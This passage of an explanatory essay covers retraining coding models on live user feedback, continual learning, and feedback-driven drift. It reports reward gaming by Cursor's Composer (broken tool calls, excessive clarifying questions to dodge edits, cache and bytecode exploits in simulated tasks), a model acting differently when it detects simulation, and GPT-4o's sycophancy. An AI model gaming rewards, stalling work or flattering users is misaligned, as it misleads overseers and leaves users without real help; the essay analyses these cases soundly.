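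Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose Composer succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time, earning 1 for success and −1 for failure. A proper attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so training makes proper attempts less likely. Training doesn't act directly on broken calls, because they are missing from the data. But the probabilities of all the model's possible outputs must add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely as proper attempts become less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. It hasn't explained how its engineers noticed the broken calls.

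In the other example, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. This was harder to spot because asking questions is reasonable when a request is unclear, and Cursor wanted Composer to do it sometimes. But the reward function didn't discourage excessive questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Engineers saw the fall in their monitoring data and changed the reward to stop it.

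Tab's reward also gives a score of zero for doing nothing. This works as intended because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked Tab for anything, so making no suggestion does little harm. But when a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug, doing nothing leaves the bug unfixed.

### Whether real users expose gaming sooner

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any flaw in how Cursor collects data or calculates rewards can become a loophole. But they argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempt, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report".

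Cursor's own examples only partly support this. Composer picked up both habits while working for real users, and their reactions didn't correct either one. They couldn't correct the broken calls, because Cursor was discarding those examples. The needless questions may well have irritated users, but Cursor caught that problem by tracking how often Composer edited code, which engineers could also track in a simulation.

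Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes more examples of this. In some simulated tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a working program. In one, it used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a library's interface. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find both.

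The argument is much stronger for tricks of this kind, which depend on the artificial setting. When a customer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted original for the model to find. Training on real work also removes the difference between fake and real environments. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell the two apart and behaves differently when it does.

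Users are less likely to catch faults they can't see, so code with a hidden security hole can still earn a high reward. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", but in both of their examples it didn't. They don't report how long either habit lasted before someone noticed, so the claim that users expose gaming sooner than simulations do is plausible for some kinds of gaming and untested for the rest.

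### What a short loop needs

Composer does only one kind of work. Cassano said that Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own product. This makes a checkpoint much quicker to test than a new version of a general chatbot, which might have become worse at medical questions or Portuguese. Most users' reactions also concern similar tasks, so training on them changes the weights in compatible ways.

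Retraining this often also requires fast feedback. As of March 2026, users usually reacted to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. If they took a week to find out whether the code worked, a five-hour retraining cycle would have little feedback to use.

Heavy traffic matters because each user reaction is noisy. In simulated training, a developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. If 12 of 16 succeed, a failed attempt is clearly worse than usual for that task. With a real user, the model gets one attempt, and if it fails, the cause could be a poor answer or a hard request. Only a large batch averages out this noise, and halving the random error takes four times as many reactions. If an update needs 100,000 reactions, a product that gets a million a day can collect them in 2.4 hours, but one that gets 10,000 a day needs ten days.

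The company must also deliver new weights quickly. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the infrastructure company that worked with Cursor, told Sequoia Capital that a full copy of Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte. Since many weights stay the same from one training step to the next, the two companies send only the changes, which can be about 20 times smaller. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and each server pauses for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new weights. The companies built this system for simulated training and also use it for the live loop.

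The model has to be good before retraining on user feedback starts, since people who dislike a model stop using it and give no feedback. Cassano called this the paradox of the method, saying "we can't use this to really create the model from scratch". Cursor first teaches its model to reason and use tools in simulations, where a bizarre answer wastes only some computing time.

Live training is still inefficient. Cassano said much of the hardware sits idle while Cursor waits for users to react to the latest checkpoint. In simulated training, Cursor avoids this wait by letting the model start new tasks while the trainer is still processing old ones, and accepts that some of the data will be slightly out of date.

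### Longer tasks lengthen the cycle

Coding agents increasingly work alone for hours. If a job takes eight hours and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five, it will have released one or two newer versions before the user judges the result, so the feedback will be about an older model. Cursor could train only on jobs that finish within one cycle, but the data would then overrepresent short tasks, and the model might get worse at long ones.

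Cassano's team was still shortening the retraining interval when he spoke, because shorter cycles made training more stable while the engineers worked out the right settings. He said they would have to extend it again as Composer took on longer work.

Long jobs also produce fewer user reactions. Someone who used to judge ten small edits in a day may now judge one finished feature. Jackson and colleagues expect each judgement to be clearer, because the user sees a complete result. But one judgement of hundreds of steps doesn't show which step went wrong.

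For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a partial remedy. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects its final score. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It then uses the hint much as Kleine Buening and colleagues use a user's follow-up message, but adjusts the model's probabilities only at that point. Cursor described the technique as part of Composer 2.5's main training run and gave no new results for the live loop.

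### The base stays the same

This retraining doesn't give Composer a new base model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two long phases before release, with continued pre-training to improve the model's knowledge and coding ability followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2. Composer 2.5 uses the same base.

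Cursor's named releases were still mostly months apart. *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* (2026) dates the first Composer to October 2025, version 1.5 to February 2026 and version 2 to March. Version 2.5 followed on 18 May. Outside tests measure each model as a whole, so they can't show how much the live loop contributes. Composer 2.5 came third on one independent index of coding agents, behind systems that ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).

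Cassano says the model learns about code libraries mainly in continued pre-training, and reinforcement learning then improves how it uses what it knows. This affects what a fast loop can teach. Suppose a user tells Composer that scipy.histogram no longer exists. A low reward can make the old function less likely within hours, but the reward is just a number and doesn't include the new function's name. If Composer tries numpy.histogram after seeing the error, and the user keeps that edit, training can reinforce it. One such case among billions of tokens would change almost nothing, so the model would learn this quickly only if many users ran into the same problem.

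Cursor went back to long training for a new base model. By May 2026 it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, using ten times as much compute. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and in November 2026 the "Models" menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer. It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continues on the new models.

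### Other developers

Cursor has published more about live retraining than other developers, some of which may do something similar without describing it. GitHub uses reinforcement learning for Copilot's edit suggestions, but an automated grader scores them, so the training doesn't depend on a user's reaction to each one.

Unlike Cursor, OpenClaw-RL, a system built by researchers at Princeton, collects data and trains at the same time. One part of it answers the user's next request while another scores the previous answer and a third updates the weights, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. It is a research framework rather than a commercial product, and it can train on one person's conversations, whereas a company like Cursor has to find changes that suit all its customers.

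## Adapting without retraining, and the dispute over continual learning

Between releases, most AI products rely on in-context adaptation to suit a customer. People who work on language models disagree about how much this can achieve, especially whether it can replace what a person learns on the job.

A new employee joins an insurance company in January to handle claims. She learns that flood claims from one district go to a surveyor first, and she stops following that rule when the company changes it in May. By July she also knows that her manager sends back any letter longer than a page, and she has a feel for which claims deserve a second look, though she would struggle to explain it. Suppose the company had given the same job to an AI system on the same day.

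### Four ways to adapt between releases

The simplest method is to keep everything in one long conversation. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. If the claims job produces 30,000 tokens of letters, files and messages a day, six months (125 working days) comes to 3.75 million tokens. A one-million-token window would be full after about 33 working days.

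Context windows are growing 30 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*. At that pace, a one-million-token window would exceed five million tokens in half a year. Epoch AI also warns that reading so much text could be prohibitively slow or expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms. A model may also use long text badly, especially if it was trained only on shorter texts.

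Chatbots with a memory feature save short facts about a user and load them into later chats. This would work well for the manager's taste in letters, but it works less well when a model can't tell which facts matter. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay in favour of using notes instead of retraining, reports that Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up stored notes where they don't belong.

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Someone can save the new surveyor rule in the morning, and every session can use it that afternoon. But a search based on a claim from Mill Lane could miss the rule, because the claim may not contain the word "surveyor" or the name of the district. In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern calls retrieval a bandaid because it works poorly for things a user doesn't know to look for. He is starting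 a company to build personal models that keep learning, so he has a stake in the question.

The model can also write notes for its later sessions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes short notes that every session loads, plus longer documentation that the model opens when needed. Many programmers already keep a file like this for their coding assistant. Writing good notes is hard because the model has to work out what information a fresh session will lack and how a few words of advice will affect it. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, Goedecke links to his discussion of a paper that found no average benefit from instructions that models wrote for themselves. He thinks the researchers prompted the models badly, and that such instructions do work if the model writes them after the task.

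| Method | What it keeps | Who benefits | How soon | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Everything in the session | The user in that session | At once | The window fills up, and a new session starts empty |
| Stored memories | Short facts about a user | That user | The next chat | The model brings up irrelevant or outdated facts |
| Retrieved documents | Files, past cases, web pages | Everyone whose system can search them | Once someone saves the document | The search misses the right passage |
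| The model's own notes | Lessons from finished work | Everyone whose sessions load them | The next session | The model leaves out the useful lesson or records a wrong one |

### How well memory works in tests

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether systems with a memory improve as feedback accumulates. It distinguishes declarative memory, which covers facts, from procedural memory, which covers how to do a task well. The surveyor rule is declarative, while knowing which kinds of letter have led to complaints, and how to avoid writing another, is procedural.

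Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used this benchmark for their training methods. It has about 20,000 cases from 11 existing datasets, including legal, academic and everyday tasks in two languages. Its simulated users respond with criticism or with actions such as "like" and "copy". Ai and colleagues tested three specialised memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, as well as plain search through old sessions. They conclude that existing memory systems are not good at using procedural knowledge, and are neither effective nor efficient enough to keep learning from feedback.

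Most of the runs used Qwen3-8B, and a stronger model might write and use memories much better. On the other hand, Li and colleagues found that simulated users give more usable feedback than real ones, even though human annotators had trouble telling the two apart.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of adapting Qwen3-8B, some of which change the prompt and some the weights. In one experiment the model studied three unrelated subjects in a fixed order, with 500 examples each: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. The researchers tested it on all three throughout and measured forgetting as

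BWT = average of (final score − score just after learning), over the earlier subjects

BWT stands for backward transfer. If a model scores 70 on finance right after studying it and 45 at the end, finance contributes −25.

GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the best-scoring versions, raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent. Revising the prompt for biology then erased nearly all of that gain on finance, even though the weights never changed. ACE, which edits a list of advice entry by entry, was slightly steadier but showed the same pattern.

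An insurance company could avoid some of this by keeping a separate prompt for each job. Its situation is also closer to another of the paper's experiments, in which the kind of task stays the same but the model's actions change what it finds at the next step. In that experiment, ACE's advice and ordinary fine-tuning each improved on the unaided model at every length of task chain, but success rates still fell as the chains got longer.

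### Why developers don't update the weights after every chat

A model that trains on something new can lose abilities it already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. If one training step follows the slope of the error on new material, the error on old material changes by roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

where η is the step size and the dot multiplies the two slopes weight by weight and adds up the results. If the slopes mostly agree, the old error falls too. If they are (1, −2) and (1, 1), the product is −1 and the old error rises by η. The new material gives the training program no reason to undo the damage.

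*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) measured this in a language model. After ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks in sequence, the model's average score on three general tests fell from 50.4 to 46.2, and its score on one of them, MMLU-Pro, fell by 6.1 points. Fine-tuning on all the tasks together left the average at 51.0, so most of the decline came from training on them in sequence. This is a problem for a model that learns from its users, because their conversations arrive in sequence.

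Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old training data with the new or by using self-distillation, the approach that Kleine Buening and colleagues applied to users' follow-ups. A form called SDFT uses worked examples in place of the follow-ups. In the three-subject experiment above, it was the only method that left every score at or above its starting level. Developers can also recover some lost ability. In one experiment in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a fine-tuned model averaged 53.4 on its earlier skills, and an extra step labelled "re-invoke" raised this to 60.2. The score on the new task fell only from 66.2 to 66.0.

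Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has founded a company on that idea. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, which would make a cure harder to demonstrate on the small models most researchers use.

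Protecting old knowledge also makes it harder to replace outdated facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* followed facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and found that distillation methods struggled to update them. In the paper's version of SDFT, the teacher is the previous model, which pulls the new one back towards its old answers. That would help an insurer's model keep its ability to write letters, but would also help preserve the surveyor rule that the company dropped in May. Reinforcement learning handled changed facts best, but its reward came from known correct answers, and noisy rewards disrupted it. An insurer whose staff still disagree about the new rule wouldn't have a reliable set of correct answers to use.

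One conversation also contains very little to learn from. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides at most one bit of information, and if 95 per cent of ratings are positive, the average is 0.29 bits. A written correction contains much more, but it is still a single example, which is small compared with everything the model learned in pre-training. A developer could train on it hundreds of times, but that risks disrupting what the model has already learned. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, even a month of someone's work is a tiny amount of data for fine-tuning and can't reliably teach a model new things, though it may bring out knowledge the model already has.

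Goedecke offers some practical evidence for this. In 2023 many people expected companies to fine-tune coding models on their own code, but he says interest largely faded because the models didn't come to understand how the code worked. He sees little reason to expect more from an automatic effort if a deliberate one fails. He admits that people rarely write up such failures, so his evidence is thin.

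His main objection is that training needs human supervision. Somebody has to restart a stuck run or abandon a bad direction, and two runs on similar data can produce models of noticeably different quality. A developer can supervise training this closely for one model with millions of users, but not every night for each of its business customers.

### What separate weights cost, and how LoRA helps

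Giving each customer their own weights also makes the model expensive to run. To produce the next token, a processor has to read the weights from memory, and it can use the same reading for many requests at once. If reading the weights takes time M and the calculations for one request take time k, a step that serves b requests takes about

t(b) = max(M, b × k)

Below b = M/k, extra requests add almost nothing to the cost. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its hardware efficiently. If the insurer ran its own copy of such a model with 300 requests at a time, each request would cost about eight times as much as it would at that volume. Patel estimates that serving a single user raises the cost more than a hundredfold.

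Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method behind the small adapters that Li and colleagues trained on user feedback, avoids most of this cost. It freezes the original weights W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. For an input x, the server calculates Wx + B(Ax). It can do the large calculation, Wx, for all customers together and then add each customer's small correction. Transformer compares the memory one adapter needs to that of a short iPhone video.

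Google already lets businesses adapt Gemini models this way. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* features the start-up Engram, which claims on its website that its models are "always training". In February 2026, the Japanese AI company Sakana published a method for producing an adapter from a document without a separate fine-tuning run.

The saving comes with a limit on what an adapter can learn. Transformer likens LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but won't turn the book into a motorcycle manual. An adapter might hold the insurer's house style and some of its rules. It is unclear whether it could hold six months of judgement about doubtful claims, and the disappointing attempts to fine-tune on company code suggest it might not.

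An adapter is also trained for one particular model. Goedecke asks what happens to six months of learning when the developer releases a successor, since the adapter may not fit it. At OpenAI's average release interval of 56 days, the insurer would have this problem about three times in six months. It could train a new adapter on its old records each time, but it would have to pay for the training and check the result again. Notes and documents can move to the new model unchanged.

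### The case for learning in the weights

Patel called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in June 2025. A year later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argued more fully for putting what models learn at work into their weights.

Patel says developers currently teach skills by building artificial tasks that a model can attempt thousands of times in parallel, with an automatic check on each attempt. This works for programming because a computer can make endless identical copies of a project. It doesn't work for winning a court case or building a company, where one attempt can take years and nobody can replay it. For jobs like these, a model would have to learn from scarce real-world experience, which current training does very badly. He estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do.

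Deployed models do get such experience, including exposure to how organisations really work and to the mistakes the models make there. By Patel's estimate, 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing goes into running models for users, and almost none of that work improves the model. He compares this to keeping a brilliant graduate student on classroom exercises and never allowing an internship. He thinks longer context windows don't solve the problem because a store of text can't keep growing forever. People compress what they experience, which he thinks helps them generalise.

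In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* he adds an analogy in which a student tries the saxophone for the first time, writes notes and leaves. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes and tries. However many students do this, no set of notes will let the last one play well on the first attempt.

The insurance case supports only part of this. Three of the four things the employee learned could be written in a short note. A model starting the job also already knows how to write letters and read policies, so it is more like a saxophonist joining a new band than a beginner. The saxophone analogy applies best to her feel for doubtful claims. But suppose 40 of the 2,000 claims she handled in six months turned out to be suspect. Forty examples are very few for current training methods, whether they update the main weights or an adapter. Patel would agree, since he says models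 must first learn to get more from each example. His argument shows why a better learning method would be valuable, but not that updating weights with today's methods would work better than good notes.

Forty cases from each of a hundred insurers would be much more useful, but developers couldn't simply pool them, because they exclude business accounts from training by default. Patel complains that laboratories throw away their most valuable data. That is fair for customers like these, though the contracts are as much a cause as the technology. He expects laboratories to offer discounts to companies that allow training on their sessions, or to withhold the best models from those that refuse.

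### The case for context and notes

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* in response to Patel's 2025 essay, so it doesn't address the later arguments. Patel had complained that models scored about five out of ten on simple jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts, and that no amount of feedback made them improve as a human assistant would. Lambert thinks this is the wrong goal because he sees no need for a language model to learn the way an employee does, just as aircraft makers stopped trying to build a bird. He expects larger models with more context and better surrounding software to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

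For the claims job, Lambert's approach depends on what the company writes down. A system with access to an email containing the surveyor rule can probably apply it, but a longer context window makes no difference if people only mention the rule at lunch. A system that learns by updating its weights would have the same problem, since it can't learn from a conversation it never receives.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes in detail how one release could hand its notes to the next. In its example, a model has a window of one million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the other half is full after 50 days. By then the developer has released a better model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and continues. The essay calls these figures close to a worst case. If the model added only 1,000 tokens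 a day, notes from the insurer's 125 working days would fill a quarter of the space set aside for them.

The compression could go wrong, because the successor has to recognize that the old surveyor rule can go and that an odd remark about a builder's invoices should stay. The essay proposes, as an untested sketch, training models for this with reinforcement learning. A model would do a task and write notes, then a fresh copy would use those notes on other tasks. The reward would depend on how well both did, minus a penalty for long notes. Most of the later tasks would resemble the first, but about one in ten would be quite different, to teach the model when to ignore its notes.

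The MemoryBench results count against today's memory systems. The essay's explanation is that models have so far been too weak to write and use good notes, which is plausible, and testing a leading 2026 model would help to check it. A company could give one copy of a model six months of notes, another an adapter trained on the same six months, and a third nothing, then compare them on the claims that arrive in month seven.

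Gwern would expect the notes to do worse. He thinks text in the context window mostly helps a model find an answer it already partly learned in training. If pre-training never covered a kind of problem, more examples in the prompt may not help. He describes an hour spent correcting a frozen model as "down the drain" because the correction never changes the weights. That overstates the loss for the surveyor rule, which a note can preserve, but it may be about right for the employee's feel for suspicious claims.

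### Whether a model can understand something new from text alone

The researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more theoretical argument in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He suggests training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

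His reason is that the concepts build on each other. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A language model calculates each token in a fixed number of layers, with information flowing only from earlier layers to later ones. So it has to make sense of the entire subject from scratch, in a few dozen steps, every time it writes a token. A student who spends months on the same book can understand the later chapters because her brain changes as she reads.

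One commenter objects that a model can write its reasoning down. Each new token goes back in as input to the first layer, so a model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 60,000 steps in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write a good explanation and build on that. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model would still be untrained in the subject when it read its own. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit it better, but concedes that current models would fail the test. According to Byrnes, nobody has tried it.

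Even if Byrnes is right, the claims job doesn't require much of this kind of understanding, because it combines familiar ideas such as "surveyor", "flood" and "one page" in a new way. His argument matters more for a company whose in-house software has thousands of interlocking parts that nobody outside the company has described, which is where he expects language models to do worst.

### Passing knowledge to the next generation of models

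Human knowledge outlasts individuals because each generation teaches the next, and developers could try something similar. Copies of one model would work in thousands of companies, and the developer would train the next version on what the copies had learned. Another commenter in the same discussion describes this as a loop in which a model learns something in context and the developer then trains it into the weights. Byrnes replies that the training loop would then be doing the learning, and he leaves open whether such a system could work.

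Simply copying the old model's output would achieve nothing. If a model trains on its own answers without any selection, the average push on its weights is

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and π(y) is the probability of each. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the pushes cancel out. The model improves only if something separates its good answers from its bad ones, such as an auditor's decision on a claim. Without a reliable check, a wrong conclusion could enter the weights and become the starting point for further wrong conclusions.

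For the insurer, the check may come late, because a customer can dispute a decision months afterward, when one or two new versions may already have come out. The company's files would also have to reach the developer. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommends publishing one's notes and documentation on the open web, where developers collect training text, so that each new model is trained on them. This could work for an author or an open-source project, but an insurer cannot publish its customers' claims.

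### The forecasts for 2026

Transformer reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". His remark did not include a date for solving it. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that learning by updating a model's weights may be closer than most people assume.

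In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) doubted that laboratories were close to a model that learned like a person. He pointed out that they were paying a supply chain of companies to build practice tasks for web browsers and Excel, and argued that there would be little point in training a model in these skills beforehand if it could soon learn like a person.

Douglas's prediction had probably not come true by late 2026, at least as most people would understand it. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, published in September, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what might prevent a radically transformed world by 2036. Part of the default answer from Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra was a failure to solve continual learning, which makes sense only if the problem was still open. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing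 improvements as numbered versions, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the same June cutoff as the version before it. A laboratory may have made more progress internally than it has announced.

The answer also depends on what counts as solved. Cursor's five-hour updates to Composer trained users' reactions into the weights, but they changed one shared model for one kind of work and didn't teach it a particular company's habits. If good notes count, Douglas could claim partial success, since *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that memory features are getting much better. It is even harder to score Lambert's 2025 forecast that memory in more powerful models would "start to appear magical" within 18 months.

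## When user feedback steers the next model wrong

A model can learn bad habits as well as good ones from user feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days because it told people what they wanted to hear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI worried about users' mental health and their emotional reliance on the chatbot. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

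OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each involved new post-training, and the company often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. The ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't say what that signal measured or how much weight the ratings had.

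Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

R = (1 − w)m + wu

where m is the main score, u is the score from thumbs ratings and w is the weight on the ratings. A candid answer has m = 0.8 and u = 0.5, and a flattering one has m = 0.6 and u = 0.9. At w = 0.2 the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At w = 0.4 the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. If two adjustments each had the same effect as raising w by 0.2, either would pass a test alone, but together they would reverse the result. OpenAI's early assessment was similar: each change had looked beneficial individually.

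OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

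The A/B test was a poor check on this change because its measures included the same kind of thumbs ratings that the new reward used, so more flattering answers could improve the result.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account, came out on Tuesday and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who asks whether to quit a job may immediately give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up, then regret quitting months later, when the rating is already in the training data.

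Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update too soon. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI had the rule but no pre-release test of whether a model followed it.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to test for sycophancy, and to block a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception even if A/B results were good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates.

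Flattery was still a concern for OpenAI in 2026, when the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers had instructions to mark down flattering ones. Their scores could help counteract users' taste for praise. But the instructions are only indirect evidence of how newer models behave, and they don't show whether those models flatter people less than GPT-4o did.

### When a model changes its own training data

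The April update went wrong in a single release, but a model can also drift over many releases. People get used to a chatbot's style, and this shapes their later requests and ratings. The developer then trains the next model on those requests and ratings.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory of this kind of loop. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely.

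Let θ be the model's weights and D(θ) the data people produce after the developer releases that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a piece of data z, the retraining rule is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θₜ)

The developer releases a model, collects new data, trains the model that fits the data best, and repeats. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model.

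Whether retraining settles depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the weights change: if the weights move a distance d, the data moves at most εd. Strong convexity, γ, means that the error curves upwards like a bowl at least as steep as one with curvature γ, so there is a single lowest point. Joint smoothness, β, means that the slope of the error changes by at most β times any change in the weights or the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

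ε < γ/β

Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing.

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, use an example with one variable that can be adapted to flattery. Let θ be the number of compliments a chatbot pays per 100 answers. Users who have no experience of its compliments want 10 on average, and users who are used to θ want 10 + εθ. If the error is half the squared difference between what users want and what they get, γ and β are both 1, so the threshold is ε = 1. The best fit is the average of what users want, which gives

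θₜ₊₁ = 10 + εθₜ

| Retraining round | Compliments when ε = 0.5 | Compliments when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| Long run | 20 | Grows without limit |

In the first case the model settles at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 compliments, twice what users originally wanted. Users now want 20 too, so the developer sees no reason in the training data to change anything. A model can therefore be stable and still have a fault that users came to like by using it.

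Retraining can also make a model swing back and forth. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, people want 0 whenever the model outputs a half or more, and 1 whenever it outputs less. The model then alternates between 1 and 0 forever as it is retrained, although a half would have the lowest error. Similarly, a developer might make answers very short after complaints about length, then very long after complaints about missing detail.

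Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is strong, provided some part of what people want doesn't depend on the model. The developer adds a penalty, δ, on large predictions. For the compliments, the rule becomes

θₜ₊₁ = (10 + εθₜ)/(1 + δ)

With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the number of compliments settles at 10/(1.5 − 1.2), or about 33, which is still more than three times what users originally wanted. The method preserves ratios better. If users originally wanted 10 compliments in personal chats and 5 in work chats, the model would settle at about 33 and 17, which is still two to one.

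Hardt also shows how to measure the model's influence from three consecutive versions. In this example, the versions produce 10, 14.67 and 18.4 compliments. The second change is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying by 1 + δ gives ε = 1.2. From this the developer could work out that users originally wanted 10 compliments. The method works only if everything else stays the same between versions, which is unlikely if a rival releases a new chatbot in the meantime.

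*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition also becomes easier to meet when only some of the data reacts to the model. If 40 per cent of the data doesn't react, an ε of 1.2 has the effect of 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the compliments settle. Older human writing could provide such data. New examples from contractors would help less if the contractors had picked up their tastes from chatbots.

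### Frequent and infrequent releases in theory

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two release schedules. With greedy deployment, the developer updates and releases the model after every example. With lazy deployment, the developer trains on many examples collected from one released version before releasing the next. Both schedules reach the stable point if ε is below γ/β.

Under the greedy schedule, both the number of examples and the number of releases needed to bring the expected squared distance from the stable point down to δ (a different quantity from Hardt's penalty) are proportional to 1/δ. The lazy schedule needs releases proportional to only 1/δ^(1/a), where a larger a means the batches grow faster. With δ = 0.01 and a = 2, and ignoring constant factors, the greedy developer needs about 100 releases and 100 examples, while the lazy one needs about 10 releases but roughly 1,000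 examples.

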